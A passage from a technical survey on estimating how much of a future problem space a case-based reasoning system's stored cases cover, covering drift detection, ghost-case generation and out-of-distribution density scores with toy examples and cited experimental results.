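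The difficulty is greater for a language-model agent, because its tasks are text and have no fixed list of features to sample uniformly. Someone has to write or collect the test tasks, and that selection becomes the assumed deployment distribution.

If the builder knows which problems are common, the general algorithm can sample them more often. On the line, sampling from the actual deployment gives an expected 94% in the second row of the table and 4% in the third. The builder can also penalize some failures more than others. Suppose a failure between 6 and 7 has a penalty of 10 and any other failure has a penalty of 1. With a uniform deployment, the average penalty per problem is 0.1 × 10 + 0.54 × 1 = 1.54. Adding a case at 6.5 would reduce it to 0.54, about a third as much, while raising coverage only from 36% to 46%.

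Leake and Wilson describe both options but leave testing them to later work. They also leave open what to do when the distribution is uneven and nobody knows its shape, which is usually the case when someone is about to deploy a new system.

### The estimates against measured accuracy

Leake and Wilson compared the estimates on four classification data sets from the UCI repository, a public collection of machine-learning data sets. The tasks are to classify internet images as advertisements or not (Ad), identify particles (MiniBOONE), classify people by income level (Adult), and predict whether consumers would find a car acceptable (Car). For all four, the program measured the Euclidean distance between problems after scaling each feature by its range.

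Leake and Wilson split each data set at random into ten parts. They built up the case base step by step from the cases in one part and took the test problems from the other nine. At each size, the program classified the test problems using the three nearest cases, and they compared its accuracy with the estimates. The Monte Carlo method used 50 points.

On Ad and MiniBOONE, accuracy neared its maximum with only a few cases, and both the leave-one-out and Monte Carlo estimates followed it closely after an initial lag. The methods differed more on Adult and Car, where full leave-one-out gave the most accurate estimates, followed by limited leave-one-out and then Monte Carlo. The design favours leave-one-out because the stored cases and the test problems are random draws from the same data. Leave-one-out would lose that advantage if a builder's first cases came from a few convenient examples.

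Group coverage isn't a percentage, so only the shape of its curve can be compared with the others. That shape was quite different and a poor match for accuracy, which levelled off while group coverage kept growing in a straight line, or nearly so.

In the version of the toy example where similarity is 1 minus the distance, the four cases on the left have a group coverage of 2.33. Replacing them with 100 cases spaced evenly between 1.0 and 1.6 raises group coverage to 21.4, even though the system still solves exactly the problems from 0.5 to 2.1. The score rises because the formula multiplies the average distance between cases by the number of cases, and that average falls only from 0.33 to 0.20. Once a group has filled its region, its average similarity hardly changes, so each further case adds about the same amount to the score. This is harmless when comparing groups of similar size, but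 it makes the score useless for deciding when to stop collecting cases.

### Predicting how many cases are enough

To look ahead, Leake and Wilson fitted a curve to the estimates made so far:

f(x) = c · (1 − (x + b)^(−p)).

Here x is the number of cases, c is the ceiling on competence, p sets how quickly competence approaches that ceiling, and b shifts the curve sideways. The curve rises steeply, bends at an "elbow" and flattens. Predictions begin only after the elbow, because the earlier points contain too little information about the ceiling.

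Even then, the predicted number of cases can be very sensitive to the fit. Suppose b is 1 and the builder wants to come within 5% of the ceiling. This takes 399 cases if p is 0.5, but about 146 if p is 0.6. Two curves that look much alike over the first few dozen cases can therefore lead to very different estimates of how many to collect.

Leake and Wilson set the target at 95% of the accuracy that the system reached with the largest case base in the experiment. After 120 cases, the errors in the predicted case-base size were as follows, as percentages of that largest size:

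| Data set | Limited leave-one-out | Full leave-one-out | Monte Carlo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ad | no prediction | 19% | 15% |
| MiniBOONE | no prediction | 27% | 2% |
| Adult | 5% | 13% | 10% |
| Car | 1038% | 15% | 18% |

Monte Carlo did best on Ad and MiniBOONE. It did worse than limited leave-one-out on Adult and worse than full leave-one-out on Car. The 1038% error means the prediction was off by more than ten times the size of the largest case base, which an unstable exponent can cause.

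These figures are for one size only. Averaged over the whole run, Monte Carlo had larger errors than leave-one-out on this task. But it could often make a prediction when the leave-one-out estimates didn't fit the curve at all, which matters to someone who needs an answer early.

Monte Carlo generally compared well with leave-one-out at predicting how much accuracy the next cases would add. On Car, it beat the limited version of leave-one-out in two of the three stages of growth but did not beat the full version. Leake and Wilson left out predictions where the fit had failed, so a method that often fails can still have a low average error.

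Monte Carlo was also faster than group coverage, and faster than full leave-one-out except on very small case bases. With 50 test points and 500 cases, it compares 25,000 pairs, while full leave-one-out compares almost 250,000. Leake and Wilson call the work a first step, and tests on four data sets with a single distance measure don't support a much stronger claim. The clearest result is that a measure that works for choosing which cases to keep can fail badly at estimating how much they cover.

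### Cases near a class boundary

In classification, a case can give the right answer to a problem that is far from it. Suppose the correct label is A for problems below 3 on the line and B for problems above 3, and the system always copies the label of the nearest case. The nearest case changes from 1.6 to 5.0 at their midpoint, 3.3, so the system is wrong only between 3.0 and 3.3. If deployment problems are spread uniformly along the line, the system's accuracy is 97%, but a sampling test with a threshold of 0.5 would still put coverage at 36%.

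The most useful new cases are also in a different place. A case at 6.5 would add ten points to threshold coverage without changing any answers. A pair of cases at 2.7 and 3.3 would move the switch to 3.0 and remove every remaining error. Adding only one of them would increase the error, because the switch would move to 3.85 with only the case at 2.7, or to 2.45 with only the case at 3.3.

Massie, Craw and Wiratunga (2005) based a method on this idea in *Complexity-Guided Case Discovery for Case Based Reasoning*. They measured how mixed the solutions are in each neighbourhood and combined this with techniques for locating boundaries to decide where to acquire new cases. Their two algorithms found cases that significantly improved accuracy on five public data sets. Leake and Wilson cite this work as evidence that competence metrics aren't necessarily good indicators of accuracy, and note that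 it agrees with their finding on the growth of group coverage.

Mislabelled cases also do the most harm near a boundary. In *Complexity modelling for case knowledge maintenance in case-based reasoning*, Massie developed a way to delete cases from the interior of single-class clusters and keep those near a boundary, but also found that removing some boundary cases can reduce errors by smoothing the boundary. The best amount of smoothing varied by domain. The approach needs a limited set of labels that many problems share, so it is hard to apply to a planner that writes a different plan for each task.

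### Searching for problems the system would doubt

Random sampling mostly draws ordinary problems. Mülâyim and Arcos (2008), in *Understanding Dubious Future Problems*, instead searched for problems likely to cause trouble. They call a possible problem dubious if it is similar enough to the stored cases to be relevant but the system's confidence in its answer is low.

The search needs a description of the features that a problem can have, a similarity measure and a confidence measure. It uses a genetic algorithm, a procedure that starts with random candidates and repeatedly selects, combines and mutates the most promising. Each candidate's score is

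confidence² × similarity factor,

and low scores are better. The similarity factor steers the search towards a band around the existing cases, neither too close nor too far away, and penalises candidates that repeat earlier finds. When this stage ends, a second search looks for more dubious problems near those already found.

Mülâyim and Arcos then compared the solution proposed for each dubious problem with the solutions of the neighbouring cases. They tested the method on a program that chose plays for four-legged robots in a soccer competition. It had 68 cases, whose solutions fell into three classes: team plays, solo plays and moving the ball back. Over 63 experiments, the first search found 59 dubious problems on average, and the second raised the total to 183. They defined six patterns:

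| Pattern | Solutions of the neighbouring cases | Experiments in which it appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Hole | All agree with the proposed solution | 95% |
| Stranger | All agree with one another but not with the proposal | 100% |
| Lost | Two or more classes, none matching the proposal | 50% |
| Border | Two classes, one matching the proposal | 85% |
| Shaky terrain | Three or more classes, one matching the proposal | 15% |
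| Outer limit | Only one neighbour, which matches the proposal | 85% |

The strangers were the most informative because they revealed a fault that a coverage percentage would not have shown. The program was proposing team plays in places where every neighbouring case was a solo play, because its designers had set it to prefer a team play whenever a case of that kind was anywhere near. Adding more cases would not have been the obvious remedy, so Mülâyim and Arcos proposed reducing that preference in the affected regions.

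The number of dubious problems can't measure coverage, however, because it depends on how much searching the program does. On the animal data, different settings produced from 6 to 29 dubious problems in the first search and from 108 to 243 in total. The search also skips problems with no similar case, because low confidence is expected there. On the line, it might report 2.2 or 4.3 but would skip 3.3, which is in the middle of one of the largest gaps. Because the search relies on the system's own confidence, it can't find problems that the system gets wrong with high confidence.

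### Competence without a guarantee of performance

In an earlier paper, *Remembering Why to Remember*, Leake and David Wilson (not Mark Wilson, who co-wrote the sampling study) argued that a compact and competent case base doesn't always perform well, especially when some problems arise much more often than others.

More than two decades later, Marquer, Badra and colleagues, including Leake, wrote in *Less is Better* (2023) that they knew of no theoretical guarantee linking a case base's competence to the performance of the system that uses it. They had not proved such a guarantee impossible, but anyone who cites a competence score as evidence that a system is fit for a job has only experiments to rely on.

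Marquer and colleagues proposed a new measure that they hope will eventually lead to a guarantee. It builds on a prediction method called CoAT, which checks whether similar problems have similar solutions across the whole case base. For example, if one house resembles a second more than a third, but its price is closer to the third's, CoAT counts an inversion. To predict the outcome for a new problem, CoAT tries each possible outcome and chooses the one that adds the fewest inversions. Marquer and colleagues define the energy of an outcome as the number of inversions it adds.

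To score a case base, they need a reference set of problems with known outcomes. For each one, they compute

loss = max(0, λ + energy of the correct outcome − lowest energy of any wrong outcome),

where λ is a safety margin. If λ is 1, the correct outcome has an energy of 3 and the best wrong one has 7, the loss is zero. If the two energies are the other way round, the loss is 5. Competence is minus the average loss, so the best possible score is zero.

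Marquer and colleagues compared a loss cut off at zero with a version without the cutoff, in which very confident correct answers could make up for errors elsewhere. They used each version to delete cases one at a time, always removing the case that contributed least. On a data set of two concentric rings, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, reached about 85% with the cutoff and stayed near 60% without it.

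Under this measure, removing a case can increase competence. That can't happen in Smyth's model, because deleting a case never adds problems to the covered set. In the experiments with the cutoff, performance rose as harmful cases were removed, stayed level as redundant ones were removed, and then fell. On three artificial data sets, the procedure reduced case bases of 50 cases to between 20% and 40% of their original size while improving performance.

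The result depended heavily on the reference set. When Marquer and colleagues deliberately left gaps in it, the procedure fitted the case base to the wrong distribution. Gaps in important areas of the initial case base also did damage, while too many cases of one class did less harm. Another weakness of the first experiments was that the competence measure and the predictor used the same energy function, which makes their agreement less surprising.

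In *EnergyCompress*, Badra, Marquer and colleagues extended the method to other predictors and tested it on 18 UCI data sets, starting with at most 50 cases per data set. For a predictor that uses the seven nearest cases, removing a quarter of the cases raised average accuracy on separate test problems from 70.9% to 78.4%. The condensed nearest neighbour method raised it by only 2.1 points. Part of the difference may be because EnergyCompress also learned from a reference set of up to 100 extra labelled problems.

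On the Iris data set, a case base selected for one predictor worked less well with another. The competence of the same records can therefore depend on the system that uses them, just as their coverage can depend on the deployment. An agent's experience memory would need to be reassessed whenever the language model that reads it was replaced.

The energy-based score uses an explicit reference set, whereas the older models used the case base to represent future problems. But the score still isn't a percentage. A builder whose reference set matches the deployment can directly measure the percentage of problems the system solves by running it on that set.

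## When new problems stop resembling old ones

A reference set that matches a system's work this year may not match it next year. Cities close roads, prices rise, and a help desk for computer games gets a rush of calls after Christmas. After such changes, a case base may no longer satisfy the representativeness assumption, which is that its cases are a fair sample of future problems.

Leake and David Wilson (1999) named the two assumptions that Leake had set out: problem-solution regularity (similar problems have similar solutions) and problem-distribution regularity (new problems resemble earlier ones). They also proposed a formula for each, so that a program could detect when either was declining. David Wilson's *Case-Base Maintenance* (2001) gives the formulas in full.

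### Measuring the two regularities

The formulas use two distances between a problem and a case. PDist is the distance the system uses for retrieval. RDist reflects how useful the case actually is, as judged by an outside evaluator. For example, RDist could be the time needed to adapt the old solution. The system doesn't need to be able to calculate RDist.

For a given problem, let N be the set of stored cases with the smallest PDist, and let R be the set of cases whose RDist is within a chosen margin of the smallest RDist. Then

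precision = |N ∩ R| / |N|,

which is the share of the nearest cases that are also among the most useful ones available. Problem-solution regularity is the average precision over a sequence of problems. Problem-distribution regularity is the share of problems in the sequence that have a stored case within a chosen PDist. In both calculations the case base grows as the sequence proceeds, because the system stores each problem with its correct solution, which may have to come from someone else.

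The toy system shows how the two measures respond when only one regularity fails. Suppose its problems are spread evenly between 1 and 2, where every problem has a case within 0.4. Then a change in the world, such as a road closure if the cases are routes, makes the solutions at 1.2 and 1.4 useless, while those at 1.0 and 1.6 still work. The system now retrieves a useless case for every problem from 1.1 to 1.5. Before it stores any new cases, problem-solution regularity falls from 100% to 60%, while problem-distribution regularity stays at 100%.

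If the problems move to between 6 and 7 instead, no stored case is within 0.5, and problem-distribution regularity starts at zero. Problem-solution regularity is still 100%, because the nearest case, at 5.0 or 8.0, is also the best one in the case base, even though it isn't good enough. The precision formula compares the retrieved case with the best stored case, not with what the problem requires, so a high score is no evidence that the system succeeds. A change that made every stored solution equally useless would also leave the score at 100%, at least until the system stored a corrected case.

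Learning can raise problem-distribution regularity. Suppose the next four problems are 6.5, 6.3, 6.8 and 6.1. The first has no stored case nearby, but once the system has stored its solution, the other three do. Regularity over the sequence is therefore 75%, although the system could solve none of the four problems from its original six cases. This figure is reasonable for a system that receives the right answer after each failure, but it would be misleading for an agent that works unattended and is never corrected.

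Monitoring problem-distribution regularity takes almost no extra computation, since the program calculates the distances during retrieval anyway. The other regularity is harder to monitor because it requires RDist for every case, and a program that could calculate RDist easily would use it to retrieve the most useful case every time. Wilson describes a partial workaround from a program called ROBBIE, which solves the problem first, then searches for a stored solution closer to the final answer than the one it started from. If it finds one, it probably retrieved the wrong case because of its similarity measure. This doesn't work everywhere. In Wilson's example, a program estimates the wrong price for a bunch of carrots, and a light bulb happens to have the right price, but the program shouldn't start treating carrots as similar to light bulbs.

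Wilson also recommends looking at the trend, not only the current value. If problem-distribution regularity is low but rising, normal learning is filling the gap, but if it is low and flat, someone has to find more cases.

Trends can help with obsolete solutions too. Wilson tested this on records of 1,302 colleges, with tuition costs that rose at a simulated rate of inflation. The program could store new cases, correct its retrieved prices by fitting a line to its recent errors, or do both. In a representative trial with 2% inflation over 15 years and five queries a year, the average errors were:

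| Colleges queried | Neither | New cases | Trend correction | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen at random | 18% | 17% | 14% | 14% |
| Similar to one another | 18% | 13% | 14% | 12% |

Adding five new cases a year helped a good deal when the queries were concentrated, but not much when they were scattered over all the colleges. The trend correction did about equally well in both rows. This was an easy test, however, because the simulated inflation affected every college in roughly the same way, so a single rule could repair the whole case base. A change such as a road closure is less uniform, because it makes some old routes useless and leaves others as good as before.

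### Filling gaps with ghost cases

Normal learning fills a gap only after problems have started to arrive there. Brian Schack, working with David Leake, tried to fill gaps in advance by adapting existing cases to problems that nobody had posed. Schack (2023), in *Case-Base Maintenance Beyond Case Deletion*, calls the results ghost cases and the whole procedure expansion-contraction compression. It works as follows:

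1. The program picks a stored case and applies an adaptation rule to it. The rule specifies how the solution should change when the problem changes by a certain amount, so the program alters the problem and the solution together.
2. It repeats this many times. It can also adapt the ghosts themselves, up to a set number of steps from a real case.
3. It pools the ghosts with the real cases, sorts them by how much each covers, and uses the condensed nearest neighbour method to choose which to keep.
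4. If there is still room, it adds the remaining cases with the highest estimated contribution to competence.

If one adaptation can bridge a distance of 0.5 on the line, three successive adaptations from the case at 5.0 produce ghosts at 5.5, 6.0 and 6.5. The ghost at 6.5 appears to solve every problem from 6 to 7, but the original case base solves none of them.

Leake and Schack tested the procedure on five public data sets of 150 to 1,728 cases each. They split each set at random into equal thirds for the initial case base, the test problems and the potential ghosts. To make a case base unrepresentative, they picked a case at random and removed every training case within a certain radius of it, but did not remove any test problems. They then compared the procedure with ordinary condensed nearest neighbour, with both methods keeping the same number of cases.

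Most of the detailed results come from a set of 781 house records, on which one adaptation could bridge a difference of 5%. When the gap had a radius of 10% or 20%, ghost cases improved competence at every size of case base. With a smaller gap or none, they reduced competence when the compressed case base was 90% or 100% of its original size, and increased it at 80% and below. Longer chains of adaptation helped more. With the 20% gap, ghosts one step away from a real case raised relative competence by between 5 and 15 percentage points, and chains of up to three steps raised it by between 17 and 27. (Relative competence is competence as a share of the highest level observed with any method and size.)

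With a medium gap, the procedure did better than the ordinary method on four of the five data sets, all except Car Evaluation. Leake and Schack left open which properties of a data set determine whether ghosts help.

They had not expected any benefit for case bases without a gap, and they attribute it to the ghosts giving the compression step more candidates to choose from. This explanation fits the poor results at full size, where the ordinary method could keep every real case and each ghost took a real case's place.

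However, the ghosts in these experiments were real records, not adapted cases. The data sets had no adaptation rules, so the program simulated adaptation by picking records close enough to a training case from within the third of the data reserved for ghosts. Every ghost therefore had a correct solution. The results show that extra correct cases in and around a gap are valuable, but they don't show that untested solutions are.

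In a further experiment on the house data, which was closer to real use, the program derived 40 adaptation rules by comparing random pairs of houses, then used them to create ghost cases and to adapt solutions. Ghost cases again improved competence and quality at every size. But competence still depended on a similarity threshold, and quality was the average similarity between the test problems and the retrieved cases, so neither measure would have dropped if the ghost cases had contained wrong prices.

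A ghost case records a prediction rather than something that worked, as an ordinary successful case does. A wrong ghost can do additional harm when it was produced by a chain of adaptations. Schack argues that it does none, because the program would have made the same mistake if it had adapted the original case when the problem arrived, but this holds only when the ghost is one step from a real case and the program would have used the same rule. For example, a toy system limited to one adaptation per problem would have failed openly on the problem 6.8. With a ghost at 6.5, it gives an answer that depends on four successive adaptations. If each is right 90% of the time and the errors are independent, the answer is right about 66% of the time, yet the competence model counts the problem as solved.

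Ghosts also hide gaps from any safeguard that checks how far a new problem is from stored experience. The problem 6.5 used to be 1.5 away from the nearest case, but now a ghost is stored at exactly 6.5. Schack suggests having an expert check the ghosts that survive compression, since checking a solution is often easier than producing one. The other suggestion is to record where each case came from and have less confidence in answers based on ghosts. This seems a minimum requirement for a system that acts by itself.

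The program also randomly chose which cases to adapt, so it tended to create ghosts where cases were already common. On the line, two thirds of the first-step ghosts would come from the four cases on the left, which already overlap. In *Towards Addressing Problem-Distribution Drift with Case Discovery* (2023), Leake and Schack instead predicted which cases would be useful for future problems and then acquired them.

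### Detecting drift through the competence model

Directing such efforts requires knowing that the problems have changed, and where. Machine learning researchers use the term "concept drift" for a change in the distribution of data over time. Comparing the features of old and new problems directly can reveal drift, but this is difficult when there are many features and their distribution has no standard form. Ning Lu, Guangquan Zhang and Jie Lu proposed comparing the problems through Smyth and McKenna's competence model instead. They published a first version in 2010 and a fuller one in *Concept drift detection via competence models* (2014).

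The method merges the old and new cases and finds each case's related set (the cases that it solves or that solve it). Several cases may have the same related set, and the method counts that set once. Each case then has one unit of weight, which it splits equally among the related sets that contain it. Averaging these weights over the old cases gives a share p for every related set, and averaging over the new cases gives a share q. In the form used by Dong, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *A Drift Region-Based Data Sample Filtering Method*, the distance between the two samples is

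d = ½ Σ |p − q|,

where the sum runs over the related sets. It is 0 if the two samples have the same shares and 1 if no related set contains cases from both.

Suppose that three new cases arrive on the line, at 1.3, 6.4 and 6.6. Merging them with the original six gives these shares:

| Related set | Share of old cases' weight | Share of new cases' weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, 1.2, 1.3, 1.4 | 19% | 11% |
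| 1.0, 1.2, 1.3, 1.4, 1.6 | 28% | 11% |
| 1.2, 1.3, 1.4, 1.6 | 19% | 11% |
| 5.0 | 17% | 0% |
| 6.4, 6.6 | 0% | 67% |
| 8.0 | 17% | 0% |

The distance is 2/3, and the largest difference is in the set around 6.5. The method can therefore locate the change as well as measure it.

Small samples can differ a lot by chance, so the 2014 method adds a permutation test. *Fuzzy Competence Model Drift Detection for Data-driven Decision Support Systems* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) describes the procedure. The program pools the old and new cases, splits them at random into two samples, calculates the distance between them, and repeats this many times. It reports drift if the real distance is larger than nearly all of the random ones. In the toy example, there are 84 ways to choose three cases out of nine, and 24 of them give a distance of at least 2/3. A difference this large would arise by chance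 29% of the time, so the test wouldn't report drift. Three new cases are too few to establish drift, even though two of them are in a region the system has never seen.

### What the competence model adds

In this example the solves relation depends only on distance, so a related set is a neighbourhood on the line. The method therefore only compares feature distributions, using overlapping neighbourhoods instead of histogram bars. It does more than this if the solves relation also takes the answers into account.

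Suppose the six original cases all have the answer "yes", and three new cases arrive at 1.1, 1.3 and 1.5 with the answer "no". If only distance counts, d is 1/3, the same as if the new answers were also "yes", and all 84 ways of dividing the nine cases give a d at least that large. If one case solves another only when they are within 0.5 and have the same answer, no related set contains both old and new cases, so d is 1. Only one of the 84 divisions gives a d that large, so the test detects drift at the usual 5% level, even though the new problems are in the most familiar part of the line.

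Lu, Zhang and Lu, in *Detecting Change via Competence Model*, the 2010 version, tested both kinds of change on artificial data. In STAGGER, which describes objects by size, colour and shape, and CIRCLES, which asks whether a point is inside a circle, the correct labels changed. In MIXED, the rule for labelling stayed the same and the distribution of the data changed. This version had no permutation test. It drew pairs of samples from the old case base repeatedly and used the largest distance it found as the threshold for drift. The error rates were:

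| Data set | Sample size | Pairs drawn | Drift missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STAGGER | 500 | 100 | 0.0% | 0.7% |
| STAGGER | 100 | 100 | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| MIXED | 500 | 100 | 0.5% | 0.8% |
| MIXED | 100 | 100 | 56.6% | 1.0% |
| CIRCLES | 200 | 10 | 2.1% | 9.5% |
| CIRCLES | 100 | 10 | 20.1% | 10.4% |

The STAGGER and CIRCLES results are the best evidence for including competence in the comparison, because a test of the problems alone would have had nothing to detect. The MIXED results show how much the method depends on sample size. Gradual change was harder to detect. When the circle's new position replaced the old one over 300 cases, the method missed the drift 77% of the time during the first 100 cases and 38% of the time in the 100 cases after the change was complete.

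The 2014 paper reports eight sets of experiments in which the method detected drift effectively and located the affected areas accurately. The 2017 study, which shares two authors with it, compared that method with two tests that work on features directly. One uses Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another. The other uses maximum mean discrepancy, which compares averages of many functions of the data. Each artificial stream contained 99 changes, and each test compared windows of 10,000 data points. The table gives the number of changes that each test detected promptly:

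| What changed | Kullback-Leibler | Mean discrepancy | Competence model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averages, larger steps | 98 | 99 | 99 |
| Averages, smaller steps | 71 | 99 | 92 |
| Correlation, large steps | 96 | 99 | 96 |
| Correlation, medium steps | 85 | 98 | 91 |
| Correlation, small steps | 31 | 50 | 41 |
| Correlation of counts, larger steps | 96 | 99 | 99 |
| Correlation of counts, smaller steps | 65 | 76 | 84 |

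False alarms ranged from 2 to 13 per stream, and no method was clearly best. The competence model usually did better than Kullback-Leibler divergence, but maximum mean discrepancy matched or beat the competence model on six of the seven streams. Adding dimensions that didn't change hurt the competence model less than it hurt maximum mean discrepancy. A version of the competence model in which the relation between two points fades with distance, rather than stopping at a fixed limit, detected 59 of the small correlation changes, compared with 41 for the original.

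Lu's thesis, *Handling concept drift in case-based reasoning systems* (2012), describes the competence-based method as more robust to small samples. The 2017 figures only partly support this. Halving the window to 5,000 points reduced prompt detections of the medium correlation changes from 91 to 69 for the competence model and from 98 to 72 for maximum mean discrepancy, but only from 85 to 80 for Kullback-Leibler divergence.

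These streams had no outcomes, and one point counted as solving another if it was close enough. The comparison therefore tested the competence model only as a way of summarising features, and did not test its advantage, which is detecting a change in the answers. For detecting a shift in the problems alone, the results give little reason to prefer it to a good direct test. Detecting a change in the answers requires new cases whose outcomes somebody has checked, and a language-model agent whose stored plans have gone out of date may not have those for some time.

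Even a significant distance doesn't mean the system has become less competent. If the three new cases on the line are at 5.1, 5.2 and 8.1, d is again 2/3, because none of them falls among the four old cases on the left. But the original case base solves all three, whereas it solved only one of the three at 1.3, 6.4 and 6.6. Wilson's problem-distribution measure, without the learning, is the share of new problems with an original case within 0.5. That share is 100% for this batch and 33% for the earlier batch.

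## Density scores for unfamiliar inputs, and how they fail

Drift tests compare one batch of problems with another, but an agent usually has to decide about one task at a time. For single inputs, machine-learning researchers use out-of-distribution (OOD) scores, which measure how much an input differs from the training data. An input is out-of-distribution if it comes from a different source than that data. The operator picks a cutoff, and the system abstains or asks for help when an input scores beyond it. In a case-based system, the stored problems take the place of the training data.

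The scores use only the inputs, so nobody has to know the right answers. This makes the scores easy to obtain, but it also means they contain no direct information about whether the system would succeed.

### Building a density and choosing a cutoff

The classic score is an estimate of probability density, which is high where known data lie close together and low where they are sparse. One way to build it is to place a smooth bump on every known point and add up the bumps. With n points on a line and Gaussian bumps of width h, this kernel density estimate is

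p(x) = 1 / (n · h · √(2π)) × Σ exp(−(x − xᵢ)² / (2h²)),

where the sum runs over the known points xᵢ. The factor in front is the same for every x, so the sum alone determines the ranking. For the six cases on the line and a width of 0.5, each case adds 1 to the kernel sum at its own position, 0.61 at a distance of 0.5, and 0.14 at a distance of 1.

The problem 2.2 then has a kernel sum of 0.96, and 5.4 has 0.73. The system can solve 5.4 but not 2.2, and any cutoff that accepts 5.4 also accepts 2.2, so no cutoff gets both right. Narrowing the bump to a width of 0.2 would fix this pair, giving sums of 0.01 for 2.2 and 0.14 for 5.4. As the width shrinks further, the ranking approaches a ranking by distance to the nearest case. But an engineer can't determine from the stored problems alone which width matches the distance over which solutions still work.

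The cutoff raises the same difficulty. *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* (Le Lan and Dinh, 2020) describes a common rule, which sets the cutoff so that the accepted region contains a fixed share of the probability, such as 95%. In practice, an engineer can set aside some known examples, decide how many of them the detector may wrongly reject, and read off the cutoff. For the toy density, the 95% rule puts the cutoff at a kernel sum of about 0.27. The detector then accepts problems from about 0.05 to 2.55, from 4.2 to 5.8 and from 7.2 to 8.8, or 57% of the line. If all problems are equally likely, the system fails on 37% of the accepted ones. The 95% is the share of familiar data that the detector accepts, and is unrelated to the system's success rate.

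Christopher Bishop proposed in 1994 that a neural network should reject inputs whose density is too low. Morningstar, Ham and colleagues (2020) report in *Density of States Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection* that this method worked in Bishop's own test, in which a model of four classes of data had to detect a fifth. Each input in that test consisted of only 16 numbers, whereas a small colour photograph consists of thousands.

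### Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour scores

Many later methods measure distances instead, usually between features, the numbers that a trained network calculates from an input just before it gives its answer. The Mahalanobis score uses the average feature vector μ of each class and a covariance matrix Σ, which records how much the features vary and how they vary together. In the form given by Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, an input with features z scores

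s = −min (z − μ) Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)ᵀ,

where the minimum is over the classes. A higher score means a more familiar input. The matrix makes a given distance count for less in directions where the known data vary a lot.

The score depends heavily on how the cases are divided into classes. If we treat the six cases on the line as one class, with a mean of 3.03, the problem at 3.0 gets a nearly perfect score even though it is in the middle of the largest gap, while the stored case at 8.0 gets one of the worst scores on the line. If we treat the three competence groups as classes, with means at 1.3, 5.0 and 8.0, the score correctly ranks 5.4 above 2.2. But it also ranks 5.6, which the system can't solve, above 2.0, which it can, because 5.6 is closer to its group's mean than 2.0 is.

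A nearest-neighbour score is the distance from the input to the closest known point, or to the kth closest, which gives a single odd example less influence. With the closest point and a cutoff of 0.5, the score classifies every problem on the line correctly. With the second closest, the distance for 5.4 rises to 2.6, while for 2.2 it is only 0.8. A lone case then can't make any problem familiar, even its own, so the score leaves out the cases that Smyth and Keane called pivotal.

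*Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Järve, Haavel and Kull, 2025) describes both scores as stand-ins for density, since a point far from the known data usually lies where the density is low. The objections to density therefore matter for these scores too, although not every proof applies to them.

### House numbers that scored higher than photographs

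By the late 2010s, deep generative models could estimate the density of whole images, and many researchers expected them to be good at recognising unfamiliar inputs. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues tested this expectation in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018). They trained the model Glow on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles. Glow turns an image into random-looking noise through a series of reversible steps, which lets it calculate the image's density exactly. They then gave Glow test images from CIFAR-10 and from SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers it had not been trained on.

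The SVHN house numbers got a higher likelihood than the CIFAR-10 test images. Nalisnick and colleagues reported averages of 2.389 bits per dimension for SVHN and 3.464 for CIFAR-10, where fewer bits mean a higher density. Each image consists of 3,072 numbers, so the difference is about 3,300 bits per image. A detector that rejected low-density inputs would have rejected the CIFAR-10 images first.

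The whole distribution of SVHN scores was shifted, so outliers weren't responsible. The same thing happened with two other kinds of generative model, and with a model trained on pictures of clothing and tested on handwritten digits. Averaging five separately trained models made almost no difference, and stopping the training early would not have prevented the effect. But a Glow model trained on house numbers did not give photographs a higher likelihood, so the effect ran in only one direction.

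Of all the inputs Nalisnick and colleagues tried on the CIFAR-10 model, images of a single colour had the highest likelihood, at 0.589 bits per dimension. This fits their proposed explanation that SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10. The two datasets have roughly the same average pixel values, but SVHN's vary less, so its images lie nearer the centre of the distribution. An approximate analysis of a simplified Glow predicted that SVHN would have the higher likelihood for any setting of the model's parameters. It also predicted that making images greyer, which reduces their variation, would raise their likelihood, and this happened for both datasets.

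The effect also occurs without images or neural networks. *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection* (Zhang and Wischik, 2022) gives an example in which the training data come from a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the unfamiliar data come from a much narrower Gaussian with the same mean. Even a perfect density model assigns the unfamiliar data a higher average log-density than the training data. If the narrow Gaussian has a standard deviation of 0.1, the difference is about 0.5 per dimension, or about 1,500 over 3,072 independent dimensions.

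Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, put this in general form. If inputs come from a distribution Q and the model's distribution is P, then

average log-density = −KL(Q‖P) − H(Q).

The first term, the Kullback-Leibler divergence of Q from the model, is what a detector should measure. The second is the entropy of Q, which is high for varied, complicated data and low for simple data. Simple inputs can score well even when they are very unlike the training data, because their low entropy outweighs the divergence.

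The toy density behaves the same way. The logarithm of the kernel sum averages 0.81 over the six stored cases. If every incoming problem were 1.3, the average would be 1.29, so these identical problems would score as more familiar than the stored cases themselves.

### Typicality

A follow-up paper, *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019), argued that the mistake was to look for the highest density. In many dimensions, a distribution can almost never produce its densest point. A standard Gaussian in d dimensions is densest at its centre, but nearly all samples lie about √d away, or about 55 for 3,072 dimensions, because the much larger volume at that distance more than makes up for the lower density. If the centre is a plain grey image, that image has the highest density, but in practice the model will never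 generate it.

The region that contains nearly all the samples is the typical set, and its members have a log-density close to the average. The proposed test takes a batch of M inputs and calculates

ε̂ = |(average of −log p over the batch) − (average of −log p over the training data)|.

The test rejects a batch if ε̂ is too large, so it catches densities that are too high as well as too low. To set the limit, the program draws many random batches of the same size from held-out familiar data and measures how much ε̂ varies among them. With the CIFAR-10 model, the test flagged 42% of two-image batches of house numbers and 100% of ten-image batches.

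The test is weakest on a batch of one, which is what an agent has when deciding on a single task. Morningstar and colleagues tried to improve on the test by measuring several statistics of each input, not just its likelihood, and estimating how often the training data produce such values. They reported better results than other methods that use neither class labels nor examples of unfamiliar data.

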